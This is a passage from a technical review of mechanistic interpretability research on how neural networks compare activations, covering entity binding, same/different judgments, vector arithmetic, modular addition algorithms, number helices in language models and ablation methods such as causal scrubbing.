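Prakash and colleagues tested each prediction on 80 pairs of stories. Changing the characters' and containers' activations between layers 20 and 34 switched the answer when they kept the drinks' activations fixed. When they let the model recompute the drinks' activations, the same change no longer switched the answer reliably. Changing only the drinks' activations switched the answer most reliably between layers 33 and 38.

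Together the experiments form a four-condition test. The joint change is gentler than in most such tests because the model itself produces the second half of the change. The same edit switched the answer when the drinks stayed fixed, so a failure to switch is unlikely to mean that the edit did nothing. The drinks-only edit is less clean because it moved both the address and the label that the model retrieves from the drink.

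After this first lookback, the last position contains a label for the correct drink, not yet the word itself. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying the last position's activation into the original story from a second one, where the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Between layers 34 and 52, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but was not the correct answer to either story. From about layer 56, copying the activation produced "tea", because the activation now contained the answer instead of a pointer whose effect depends on the rest of the text.

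Another experiment used stories that say whether one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues took a story where Bob cannot see Carla, so the correct answer about her cup is "unknown", and copied in activations from a version where he can see her. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only the activations at the sentence about who can see whom had no effect, and neither did replacing only those at the question and everything after it. Replacing both sets together made the model name the drink.

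They explain this as a pointer and an address that have to match. However, the results in the four conditions are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which would also occur if the model required two separate pieces of information and never compared them. These results are therefore weaker evidence of a comparison than the experiments on characters and drinks. A test with two different visibility labels, either of which could appear on both sides, would distinguish between the two explanations.

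The three models could still answer questions about stories with three characters who did not see each other, and Qwen appeared to use the same mechanism for these stories. None of the models consistently solved three-character stories that included statements about who could see whom.

### Longer lists need more than one kind of match

Both studies mostly used texts with two or three items, where "first" and "second" are easy to tell apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 items. It covered ten tasks and nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

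Their method was to copy the activation at the last position from one text into another, with the two texts arranged so that each kind of pointer would lead to a different answer. A shortened version has four people:

| Place in list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

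Before the copy, the answer to the original text is "tea". If the copied activation contains a place in the list, the model should look for the second item and answer "jam". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism. If the activation contains the name Ann, the model should find Ann in the original text and answer "ale", which they call the lexical mechanism. If it contains a pointer to pie itself, the model should answer "pie", which they call the reflexive mechanism.

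The reflexive mechanism is useful because these models can only attend to earlier words. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model needs to find Tim, whose name comes before "tea" in the list. The activation at "Tim" therefore cannot contain information about tea, so searching for tea there would fail. Instead, the activation at "tea" can store a pointer to Tim, which the model retrieves at the question and uses at the last position.

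In lists of 20, the positional mechanism almost entirely controlled the answer for items at the beginning and end. For items in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's answers, and many of the other answers named something from a neighbouring position. The decline grew steadily as lists became longer. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on the same model and also found that the mechanism worked well at the edges of a list but much less well in the middle.

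Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combination with a formula. The score for the item in place i is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the places indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers. A bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. When σ is half a place, an item next to p gets 14% of the positional score of the item at p. When σ is two places, it gets 88%, so position alone barely distinguishes the two items. The lexical or reflexive pointer adds a sharp peak at one place.

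They fitted the weights to some of the results from Gemma-2-2b and predicted the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, predictions from the full formula scored about 0.95. A model with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all places as equally likely. When the answer was the last of the three items in its group, removing the lexical term reduced the score from 0.94 to 0.75. When the answer was the first item, removing the reflexive term reduced the score from 0.95 to 0.69.

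Positional matching depends on the degree of the relation, since the model is more likely to select an item close to the indicated place than one further away. But a difference of one place has a larger effect near the ends of the list than in the middle, so the effect of position measured in a list of three would not hold for most of a list of 20.

Copying the last activation changes only one side of the match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got better evidence that the other side is necessary by removing it. In one variation, the answer to the second text was "cod", a word that appeared nowhere in the original. Copying the last activation just before the model retrieved its answer did not make it say "cod". Copying it one layer later did, so the model could name something absent from the text. The earlier activation therefore had to contain a pointer that worked only if something in the text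 matched it.

They also inserted filler sentences between the items. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first item, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. They suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook material in the middle of long texts.

Lee and colleagues studied binding with a method that separates the parts of queries and keys that interact. They isolated one set of dimensions for an item's order and another for its identity. In each set, the main direction of variation distinguished queries from keys, and the next two encoded order or identity, depending on the set. Two matching activations therefore need not lie close together, as with the character counts and line widths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

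*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used the intervention from Gur-Arieh and colleagues to compare models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The text-only models relied mainly on position, while the others relied mainly on the content of the items, even when answering questions about text. Relying on position tends to fail in texts longer than those in training, so two models with the same score on short lists could perform very differently on long ones.

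*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) adds a safeguard to the label swap by estimating the average activations for "first pair" and "second pair" from half of the names, then exchanging them at the question for names from the other half. If the answer switches, the label must work for names not used in the estimate. But the exchange changes only the question's side, and showing that the answer depends on the match would also require a matching change in the list.

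### Are two objects the same?

Unlike the binding tasks, in which a model uses a match to find something else, some tasks only require the model to judge whether two things match. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers to judge whether two objects in an image had the same shape and colour. These models divide an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The 16 shapes and 16 colours made 256 possible objects.

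In a harder task, the model saw two pairs of objects and judged whether the pairs had the same relation. The correct answer was "same" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Lepori and colleagues focused on a model pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. This model scored above 98% on new images in both tasks.

The model processed the objects in two stages across its 12 layers. In the early layers, which Lepori and colleagues call the perceptual stage, the patches of each object attended mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects then increased and peaked around the sixth layer, at the start of what they call the relational stage. In the task with two pairs, attention between the objects in each pair peaked before attention from one pair to the other.

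Lepori and colleagues intervened on the activations to test what the model compares, since attention patterns alone do not show this. They used a training procedure to find one part of each object's activations that carried its shape and another that carried its colour. When two objects differed only in colour, replacing the colour part of one with that of the other changed the model's answer to "same". This worked in the early layers but not from layer 5 onwards, presumably because the model had already used the information by then.

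Replacing one object's colour does not show whether the model compares the two colours or recognises combinations it learned in training. In a more informative experiment, Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour or shape in both objects with something new. When the two objects differed in colour, the researchers gave both the same new colour vector and checked whether the answer became "same". When the objects were identical, they inserted two different new vectors and checked whether the answer became "different".

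Both edits overwrite the same parts of both objects with unfamiliar content, but they differ in whether the content in the two objects matches. A model that processed each object's colour separately could not distinguish the two cases, so success depends on a relation between the activations. The experiment also tests transfer, because the model never received those vectors in training.

The result depended on how Lepori and colleagues made the new vectors. Adding the vectors for two real colours or shapes worked well, and averaging them worked to some extent. Drawing each number in the vector separately from its usual range had limited success, and completely random vectors failed. The comparison therefore works for more than a list of known objects, but not for every pair of equal vectors. Random vectors may lie so far from ordinary activations that their failure is weak evidence about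 the comparison itself.

In the task with two pairs, the model also has to compare the results of two comparisons. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could classify a pair's objects as same or different almost perfectly from the pair's activations. When Lepori and colleagues added the probe's direction for "different" to the activations of a pair of identical objects at layer 5, the model reliably behaved as if the objects differed. As a control, they added the direction for the relation the pair already had, which had little effect.

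In deeper layers, the probe could still decode the judgment at those positions, but intervening there quickly stopped affecting the model's answer. Even at layer 5, the direction represents a relation, and the experiment changes it for one pair at a time. If the model compares the two judgments, reversing both should restore the original answer.

Lepori and colleagues also examined failures by training models from scratch on only 32 of the 256 objects. To help these models, they added two training objectives. One encouraged the model to keep shape and colour in separate parts of the activation, and the other encouraged attention to operate first within objects and then between them. The table gives accuracy on new images, where guessing would score 50%.

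| Added objective | Two objects, familiar combinations | Two objects, new combinations | Two pairs, familiar combinations | Two pairs, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | | | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either objective was enough for two objects. For two pairs, a model with separate shape and colour but no help with the relational stage stayed close to chance. It had a better description of each object but did not learn to compare the pairs. The attention objective alone raised accuracy on the training images to 66.1%, but accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Because the attention objective affects both stages, these results do not completely isolate the relational stage.

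Two clear stages are also not always necessary or sufficient for high accuracy. Two models with other kinds of initial training, DINO and MAE, showed no clear division into stages but scored 87.7% and 93.4% on the task with two pairs. When Lepori and colleagues tested DINOv2 on realistic images of pairs of objects, it showed the stages but scored only 48%, while the CLIP model scored 93.9%. Attention from one object to another can suggest where a comparison might happen, but only the edits to both objects showed that the CLIP model's answer depended on whether they matched.

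## Offsets and angles: arithmetic on activations

Suppose the offset from a model's activation for "France" to its activation for "Paris" resembles the offset from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The model could then find Poland's capital by calculating the French offset and adding it to its activation for "Poland". Williams cites a 2013 example of such parallel offsets, in which Mikolov and colleagues took an early language model's vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and got a vector close to the one for "queen". But the researchers did this arithmetic outside the model, so the finding does not show that the model does it too.

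### A vector that turns countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for arithmetic inside language models. They prompted the models with one worked example, such as the capital of France, followed by a question, such as the capital of Poland. Because each part of a transformer adds its output to the activation it receives, they could decode the activation at the last position after every layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

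In GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, the decoded word in one run was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. The feed-forward part of layer 19 made the difference by adding a vector, o:

activation that decodes to "Warsaw" = activation that decodes to "Poland" + o.

To test whether o worked for other countries, they saved it from this run and substituted it for the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 while the model processed new inputs. These were repeated nonsense sequences such as "table mug free China", which lead the model to predict "China" but don't indicate that the task involves capitals. With o inserted, the model predicted "Beijing".

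They also extracted one vector for capitalising words and one for putting verbs into the past tense. The results varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Right word became the top prediction | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present tense to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The vector often raised the right word without bringing it to the top, and capitals rose on average from about tenth place in the model's predictions to about third. When the vector had no real effect, the country usually remained the top prediction, though sometimes a wrong city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT2-Medium had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals. In GPT-J, a larger model, the same procedure worked well for upper case but less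 well for capitals and past tenses. The researchers found no sign of the mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one.

A further experiment compared adding the upper-case vector with subtracting it, two changes of equal size. The intact model scored 41% on questions that required a capitalised colour word, and removing the top third of its feed-forward layers reduced this to 4.5%. Adding the vector in place of those layers raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it reduced accuracy to zero, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not only on its size.

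### Adding a vector is not comparing two activations

These experiments show that the model's answer can depend on o, and that the same o works for many countries. Williams treats this as a hint of causal sensitivity to a relation between activations. In an extension he calls somewhat speculative, the model calculates the offset from France to Paris in the worked example and then applies the same offset to Poland.

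The published experiment does not establish this. Adding a fixed vector changes one activation without comparing it to another. The nonsense inputs contained no example pair, so the model had no French offset to calculate while processing them. Training could have stored o in the feed-forward weights, and the example in the original prompt would then only indicate that the question is about capitals.

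Another result fits this explanation. When the prompt had already stated Poland's capital, the decoded word became "Warsaw" without first being "Poland", and the model hardly needed its later feed-forward layers. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 of these layers cut accuracy on the colour task by 17% when the model could copy its answer from the prompt, but by 73% when it had to capitalise the word. So the feed-forward layers seem to supply the answer when the prompt doesn't contain it. This doesn't rule out Williams's version, since he suggests that those layers might calculate the offset.

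To decide between the two, an experimenter would have to change the offset in the example pair and check whether the answer changes to match. Suppose the activations are (1, 2) for France, (4, 3) for Paris and (2, 5) for Poland. The offset from France to Paris is (3, 1), and adding it to Poland's activation gives (5, 6).

| Change to the example | Offset from France to Paris | Result if the model calculates the offset | Result if it adds a stored vector |
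|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (5, 6) | (5, 6) |
| Add (0, 2) to Paris | (3, 3) | (5, 8) | (5, 6) |
| Add (0, 2) to France | (3, −1) | (5, 4) | (5, 6) |
| Add (0, 2) to both | (3, 1) | (5, 6) | (5, 6) |

Changing the words of the example would be a weaker test. If the prompt paired France with "French" instead of "Paris", the model would probably answer "Polish", but it could be switching to a second stored vector, for languages. The experimenter should use offsets that match no familiar relation but still put the calculated point near an identifiable word. If half the shift then moves the result half as far, the model is probably not relying on stored vectors.

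*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it compares the added vector with actual offsets. Its small transformers learned analogies between two categories of entities, with a special token, f, standing for the mapping from one category to the other. At the position of f, attention retrieves information about the source entity eₛ, and the model adds this to the vector for f. The sum approximates the target entity:

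eₜ ≈ eₛ + f.

The offset eₜ − eₛ grew more similar to f during training, so f, the vector the model adds, came to match a relation between entities. However, f is a learned vector for a token in the input, whereas Williams's account requires the model to derive this vector from an example pair.

### Two ways to add on a circle

In small networks trained on modular addition, researchers can write out exactly how the output depends on two activations. Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two ways that networks perform it.

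Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the initial activations for a and b are

(cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).

On a clock face with twelve numbers, w is 30 degrees. Networks usually learn several circles at once, with a different w for each.

The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates:

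cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

This gives the point on the circle for the sum. The network then scores each possible answer c by taking the dot product of this point with the point for c, (cos wc, sin wc). By the same kind of identity, the score is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 12, the answer 8 scores 1, its neighbours 7 and 9 score 0.87, and 2, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

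The "pizza" algorithm adds the activations instead of their angles. The sum of the two points is

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second bracket gives the direction, which depends only on a + b. The part in front gives the length, which depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 12, the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 6) both add up to 8, and their summed activations both point at 120 degrees, but the first sum has length 1.73 and the second has length 1.

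The network still has to turn this direction into an answer. The point for 8 is at 240 degrees, so it must double the angle. It must also recognise that 10 + 10, which also makes 8 modulo 12, produces a sum at 300 degrees, directly opposite the others. Absolute values solve both problems, because they ignore the sign that distinguishes opposite points and because, for any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

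Zhong and colleagues use the average of the two activations, which halves the length. Applying the approximation to the average and taking the dot product with the point for c gives

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the separation between a and b. The table shows scores for the correct answer, 8.

| Pair | Length of summed activations | Clock score | Pizza score |
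|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 5) | 1.73 | 1 | 0.87 |
| (2, 6) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 7) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their activations cancel. The same is true of 3 and 9. With only this circle, a pizza network cannot distinguish 1 + 7, which is 8, from 3 + 9, which is 0 modulo 12. Other circles help because numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another.

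The two formulas respond differently to joint interventions. Moving a back one step and b forward one step changes (3, 5) to (2, 6) and preserves the sum. The clock score for 8 stays at 1, while the pizza score falls from 0.87 to 0.5. Moving both forward one step instead gives (4, 6). This preserves the separation, and both networks' best answer becomes 10.

The pizza algorithm is therefore causally sensitive to the angle between the two activations, but this sensitivity lacks success relevance because the task does not require it. The correct answer is 8 whether the numbers are close together or far apart, and sensitivity to their separation only makes some answers less certain.

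### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight. They argued that ordinary attention provides the multiplication the clock needs. The fixed-attention network can only add the activations before passing them to its feed-forward part, whose units can easily calculate absolute values.

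They tested this by keeping only one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network's initial activations. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, the network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular separations between the two inputs. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. The network with ordinary attention answered every pair correctly with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not vary with separation.

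Zhong and colleagues introduced two measures to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, uses the gradient of a score, which lists how quickly the score changes as each number in an activation changes. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the gradient for a's activation and the gradient for b's. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the activations matters, so a small change to either one has the same effect and the similarity is 1. For the clock formula, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which is 0.5 for (3, 5) and −0.5 for (2, 6), and averages 0 over all pairs.

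A value near 1 also predicts the result of a joint intervention. If a small change to a's activation has the same effect on the score as the same change to b's, then adding the change to one activation and subtracting it from the other should leave the score almost unchanged.

Distance irrelevance uses only the scores for correct answers. It groups the pairs by their difference, a − b, and divides the average spread within these groups by the spread across all pairs:

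distance irrelevance = average standard deviation within groups / standard deviation over all pairs.

The measure is 0 if the difference determines the score, as in the pizza formula, because there is then no spread within a group, and it is close to 1 if the difference contributes nothing. A perfect clock would score exactly 1 on every correct answer, leaving no spread to divide, so the measure depends on the small irregularities of real networks.

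| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Interpretation by Zhong and colleagues | pizza | clock |

They then trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like values, and wider networks switched later. These results cover only networks whose initial activations formed circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

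### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue against treating the clock and the pizza as competing algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats them as two implementations of a strategy based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4 and remainder 2 when divided by 3.

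In McCracken and colleagues' account, networks do something similar but less exact. The neurons for one circle respond when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. Another circle orders the numbers differently, so its neurons respond to a different group. The correct answer is the number that is in all the groups. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and they found this pattern in both transformers and purely feed-forward networks.

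In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the supposed clock and pizza networks also have equivalent internal geometry. They took the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and analysed the inputs to all the neurons for one circle together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as sums of two points on a circle do. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same in hundreds of newly trained networks and conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

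A feed-forward network trained for comparison received the activations for a and b side by side instead of added together. It kept the two positions in four separate dimensions, and how strongly its neurons responded hardly depended on the separation between the positions. Sensitivity to the separation therefore seems to come from adding the activations early.

The clock formula has an average gradient symmetricity of 0, while the supposed clock network scored 33.36%, which is consistent with this conclusion. But the two released networks still differ widely in distance irrelevance, which concerns their final scores rather than their early activations. A network's first neurons could respond to the separation while later steps remove most of its effect on the answer. Someone who intervened on the separation would then need to specify whether they were claiming sensitivity in those neurons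 or in the output.

Researchers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, credits the 2025 framework with unifying all known algorithms for addition. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as using the clock.

### Number helices in language models

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tests three of them on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

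Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activation for a number combines a position along a line with positions on several circles. A point that moves along a line while it goes round a circle traces a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. They describe each number a with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

T is the number of steps in a full turn. The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, so 7, 17 and 37 share a position on it. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A fitted matrix converts the nine quantities into an approximate activation.

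To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers ran a problem such as 14 + 25 and replaced the activation at "14" with the helix approximation for 37. They then measured how much this raised the score for 62, the answer to 37 + 25. The table gives GPT-J's average increase over 100 pairs of problems, at the best layer for each kind of replacement.

| Replacement for the first number's activation | Increase in the score for the new answer |
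|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with as many terms | 3.09 |

The helix achieved about 86% of the effect of the real activation and did better than the nine directions of greatest variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal relevance. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged performance about as much as removing the entire activation. The helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, the directions of greatest variation had an effect of 6.65 and the helix only 5.16, which suggests that the activations contain structure the helix doesn't capture.

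This intervention shows that the model uses the helix for one number when it adds, but not how it combines the two numbers. To find out, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for both numbers to the last position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

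They also tested this account in individual neurons. They replaced most of GPT-J's neurons with their averages and found that the remaining 1% or so were enough to solve 80% of the problems. They then replaced the inputs to these remaining neurons with values from a formula based on the helices for a, b and a + b, which retained roughly 75% of the performance that the actual inputs gave.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that a helix for the sum appears, and suggest that the model creates it by multiplying sines and cosines, as in the clock formula. They could not isolate this multiplication in the model, although it is the step most relevant to a relation between activations. In GPT-J the feed-forward layers contribute most to building the sum, and in the small networks feed-forward layers could complete the pizza algorithm without multiplying activations. The helix for the sum had less causal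 influence in Llama3.1-8B, which may combine several methods, than in the other two models.

A joint intervention on one circle could help to identify the method. In 37 + 25, the two numbers occupy positions 7 and 5 on the circle for the last digit. An experimenter could move them to 8 and 4 without changing the line or the other circles. No actual number has the resulting combination of positions, so a stored answer for a particular pair would not cover it. The experimenter would also have to check that the unusual activations did not disrupt the model in other ways. Under the clock formula, this circle would support a last digit of 2 as strongly as before, because 8 + 4 and 7 + 5 both end in 2. Under the pizza formula, its support would weaken from 0.81 to 0.31, because the two positions are further apart.

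## What ablation can show about a relation

When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from a number's activation, the damage showed that the model depends on the helix, but not that it compares two helices. Deleting an activation also changes its distances, angles and offsets relative to every other activation, so the effect of losing a relation is mixed with that of losing the activation's own content. An ablation is evidence about a relation only if it disturbs the relation and leaves as much else as possible unchanged.

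### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Suppose a network judges whether two objects have the same colour. Each object's activation is (3, 1) if the object is red and (3, −1) if it is blue. Later layers take the dot product of the two activations, which is 10 if the colours match and 8 if they differ. They answer "same" if the dot product is above 9. Both colours are equally common and half of the pairs match.

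| Ablation of the first activation | New value | Dot product with the second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 10 or 8, always correct | 100% |
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 50% |
| Mean | (3, 0) | 9 | 50% |
| Resampling from a random input | (3, 1) or (3, −1) | 10 or 8, correct half the time | 50% |

Each activation is an average, (3, 0), plus a deviation that depends on the input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling replaces the deviation with one from another input, which keeps the activation typical.

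Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the network. All three ablations delete the first object's colour. Zero ablation also produces a dot product far outside the usual range, and resampling often makes a red object look blue.

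None of these drops is evidence that the network makes a comparison. Accuracy would also fall to 50% with each method if the network only had to name the first object's colour, and it would fall too if the network had a stored answer for each pair.

### Re-pairing activations across inputs

A researcher can break up pairs of activations without introducing new ones. For example, if one input has two red objects and another has two blue objects, the researcher can swap the activations for the second object between the two inputs. The same four activations remain, but each red one is now paired with a blue one.

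| Reader | Outputs before | Outputs after | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10, 10 | 8, 8 | −2 |
| Additive: sum of second coordinates | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Conjunction: 1 if both are red | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5 |

This exchange cannot change the additive reader's average output, because each activation contributes the same amount whatever its partner. A drop in the average therefore rules out readers that only add separate contributions. The conjunction reader could still produce a drop, because the drop in this exchange is half the interaction term from the four-condition test, which cannot rule out that reader either.

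The argument applies to the average of a continuous output, not to accuracy. Accuracy on the original questions could fall simply because the second activation now describes the wrong object. The new pairs may also be unusual, like the mixed pairs in the four-condition test.

### Replacing the attention pattern

Another option is to leave the activations alone and change how attention combines them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives a simple way to do this. For the chosen heads, it replaces the weight that position i gives to position j with

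A(i, j) = 1/(i + 1) if j ≤ i, and 0 otherwise.

Positions are numbered from 0, so position 3 gives a weight of 0.25 to itself and to each of the three positions before it. Suppose its original weights were 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the values were 10, 20, 20 and 20. The head's output there changes from 13 to 17.5, although the values stay the same.

If performance drops when attention heads are made to weight all positions equally, the model needed their uneven weighting. That weighting may not depend on comparing activations, because the ablation would also remove the pattern of a head that always attends to the previous token, or to any name. A more selective ablation would keep the head's average preference for each position and each key, and remove only the part of the attention score that is specific to the query-key pair. A drop in performance would then show that the model needs that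 part, but not which relation between the activations produces it.

Freezing a head's attention pattern helps trace how an edit affects the answer. The researcher edits one activation but forces the head to use the attention weights from the unedited run. If the edit changes the answer normally but not with frozen weights, its effect depended on the pattern, not on the content the head carried. If freezing makes no difference, the feed-forward layers may still compare the activations, as they can in networks with fixed attention.

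To remove a whole attention head, a researcher has to zero its output before the attention layer mixes the heads together. Suppose two heads output 4 and 2, and the layer then mixes them into their sum and difference, (6, 2). Removing the first head before the mixing gives (2, −2). Setting the first number to zero after the mixing gives (0, 2), which still contains contributions from both heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared the two methods on GPT-2 small. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

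### Removing the subspace in which the comparison is made

In the colour example, the pairs differ only in the second coordinate. Setting it to zero in both activations makes the dot product 9 for every pair and leaves the first coordinate unchanged. This is more precise than deleting the activations, but it also removes the information about each colour, so a network that never compared the colours could fail too.

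The researcher can narrow the ablation further by removing the coordinate only from the keys of one head, as Kamath and colleagues did with the features for names of aunts. Every other part of the network still receives the colours. If the network can still name each colour but can no longer identify whether they match, the failure is not due to a general loss of colour information, although it could still be due to a fixed bias in that head towards one colour.

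In a real network, the researcher also has to find the subspace. One method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this with new probes until they fail. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a non-linear probe may still recover the property afterwards. The removal can also damage other properties encoded in overlapping directions. Removing a random subspace of the same size gives a baseline for this damage, but some subspace edits change behaviour through routes the model does not normally use.

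### Causal scrubbing

The ablations described so far remove something that might matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead randomises everything that should be irrelevant if a hypothesis is true. If the network still performs about as well, the hypothesis captures most of what matters.

The researcher draws two diagrams, one of the network's computation and one of the proposed explanation, and specifies which parts correspond. In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A encodes whether the first number is greater than 3, activation B encodes whether the second is, and a later activation encodes whether either is. Under this hypothesis, A encodes the same thing on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so A's value on one input can be replaced with its value on the other.

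The algorithm works back from the output towards the input, replacing as many activations as the hypothesis permits. It replaces an activation that matters with one from a random input that has the same value for the relevant feature, and an activation that doesn't matter with one from any input. The researcher then compares the network's performance with and without the replacements.

A researcher can express the hypothesis that only the relation matters by treating the two activations as a single part of the network and matching it to one feature, such as whether the colours are the same. The hypothesis then permits replacing a pair of red activations with a pair of blue ones from another input. The dot-product reader still gives 10. The conjunction reader changes from 1 to 0, and the additive reader from 2 to −2, so the hypothesis fails for both. Each replacement pair comes from one input,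 so its two activations normally occur together.

Under the weaker hypothesis that each activation's colour matters, a red activation could be replaced only with another red one. The dot-product reader would pass this test too, because replacements that preserve both colours also preserve whether they match. Passing the weaker test is therefore no evidence for the relational hypothesis.

Even the relational test has gaps:

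- A network that ignored both activations would pass. The researcher should also permit replacements that change the relation and check that performance falls.
- A table with "same" stored for red–red and blue–blue would pass, because scrubbing uses only pairs that occur in the data. New colours would expose it.
- Activations that already contained the answer would pass, since every replacement with the same relation has the same answer. Asking "are they different?" on some inputs would separate the relation from the answer.

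Causal scrubbing is also difficult to apply to distances, because it permits a replacement only if the relevant values are exactly equal, and two pairs of activations in a real model will almost never be exactly the same distance apart. The researcher could group similar distances together. Redwood Research also tried a generalised version, in which a hypothesis specifies how likely each replacement should be, but reported that it had unresolved conceptual problems.

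Redwood Research applied the method to "induction", in which a model continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting B after "A B … A". Their first hypothesis was that a head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction was likely to help. A revised hypothesis, which let the head compare three consecutive tokens and added some other routes for information, recovered 86%. The model relied on matching, but the first hypothesis was too simple about what it matched.

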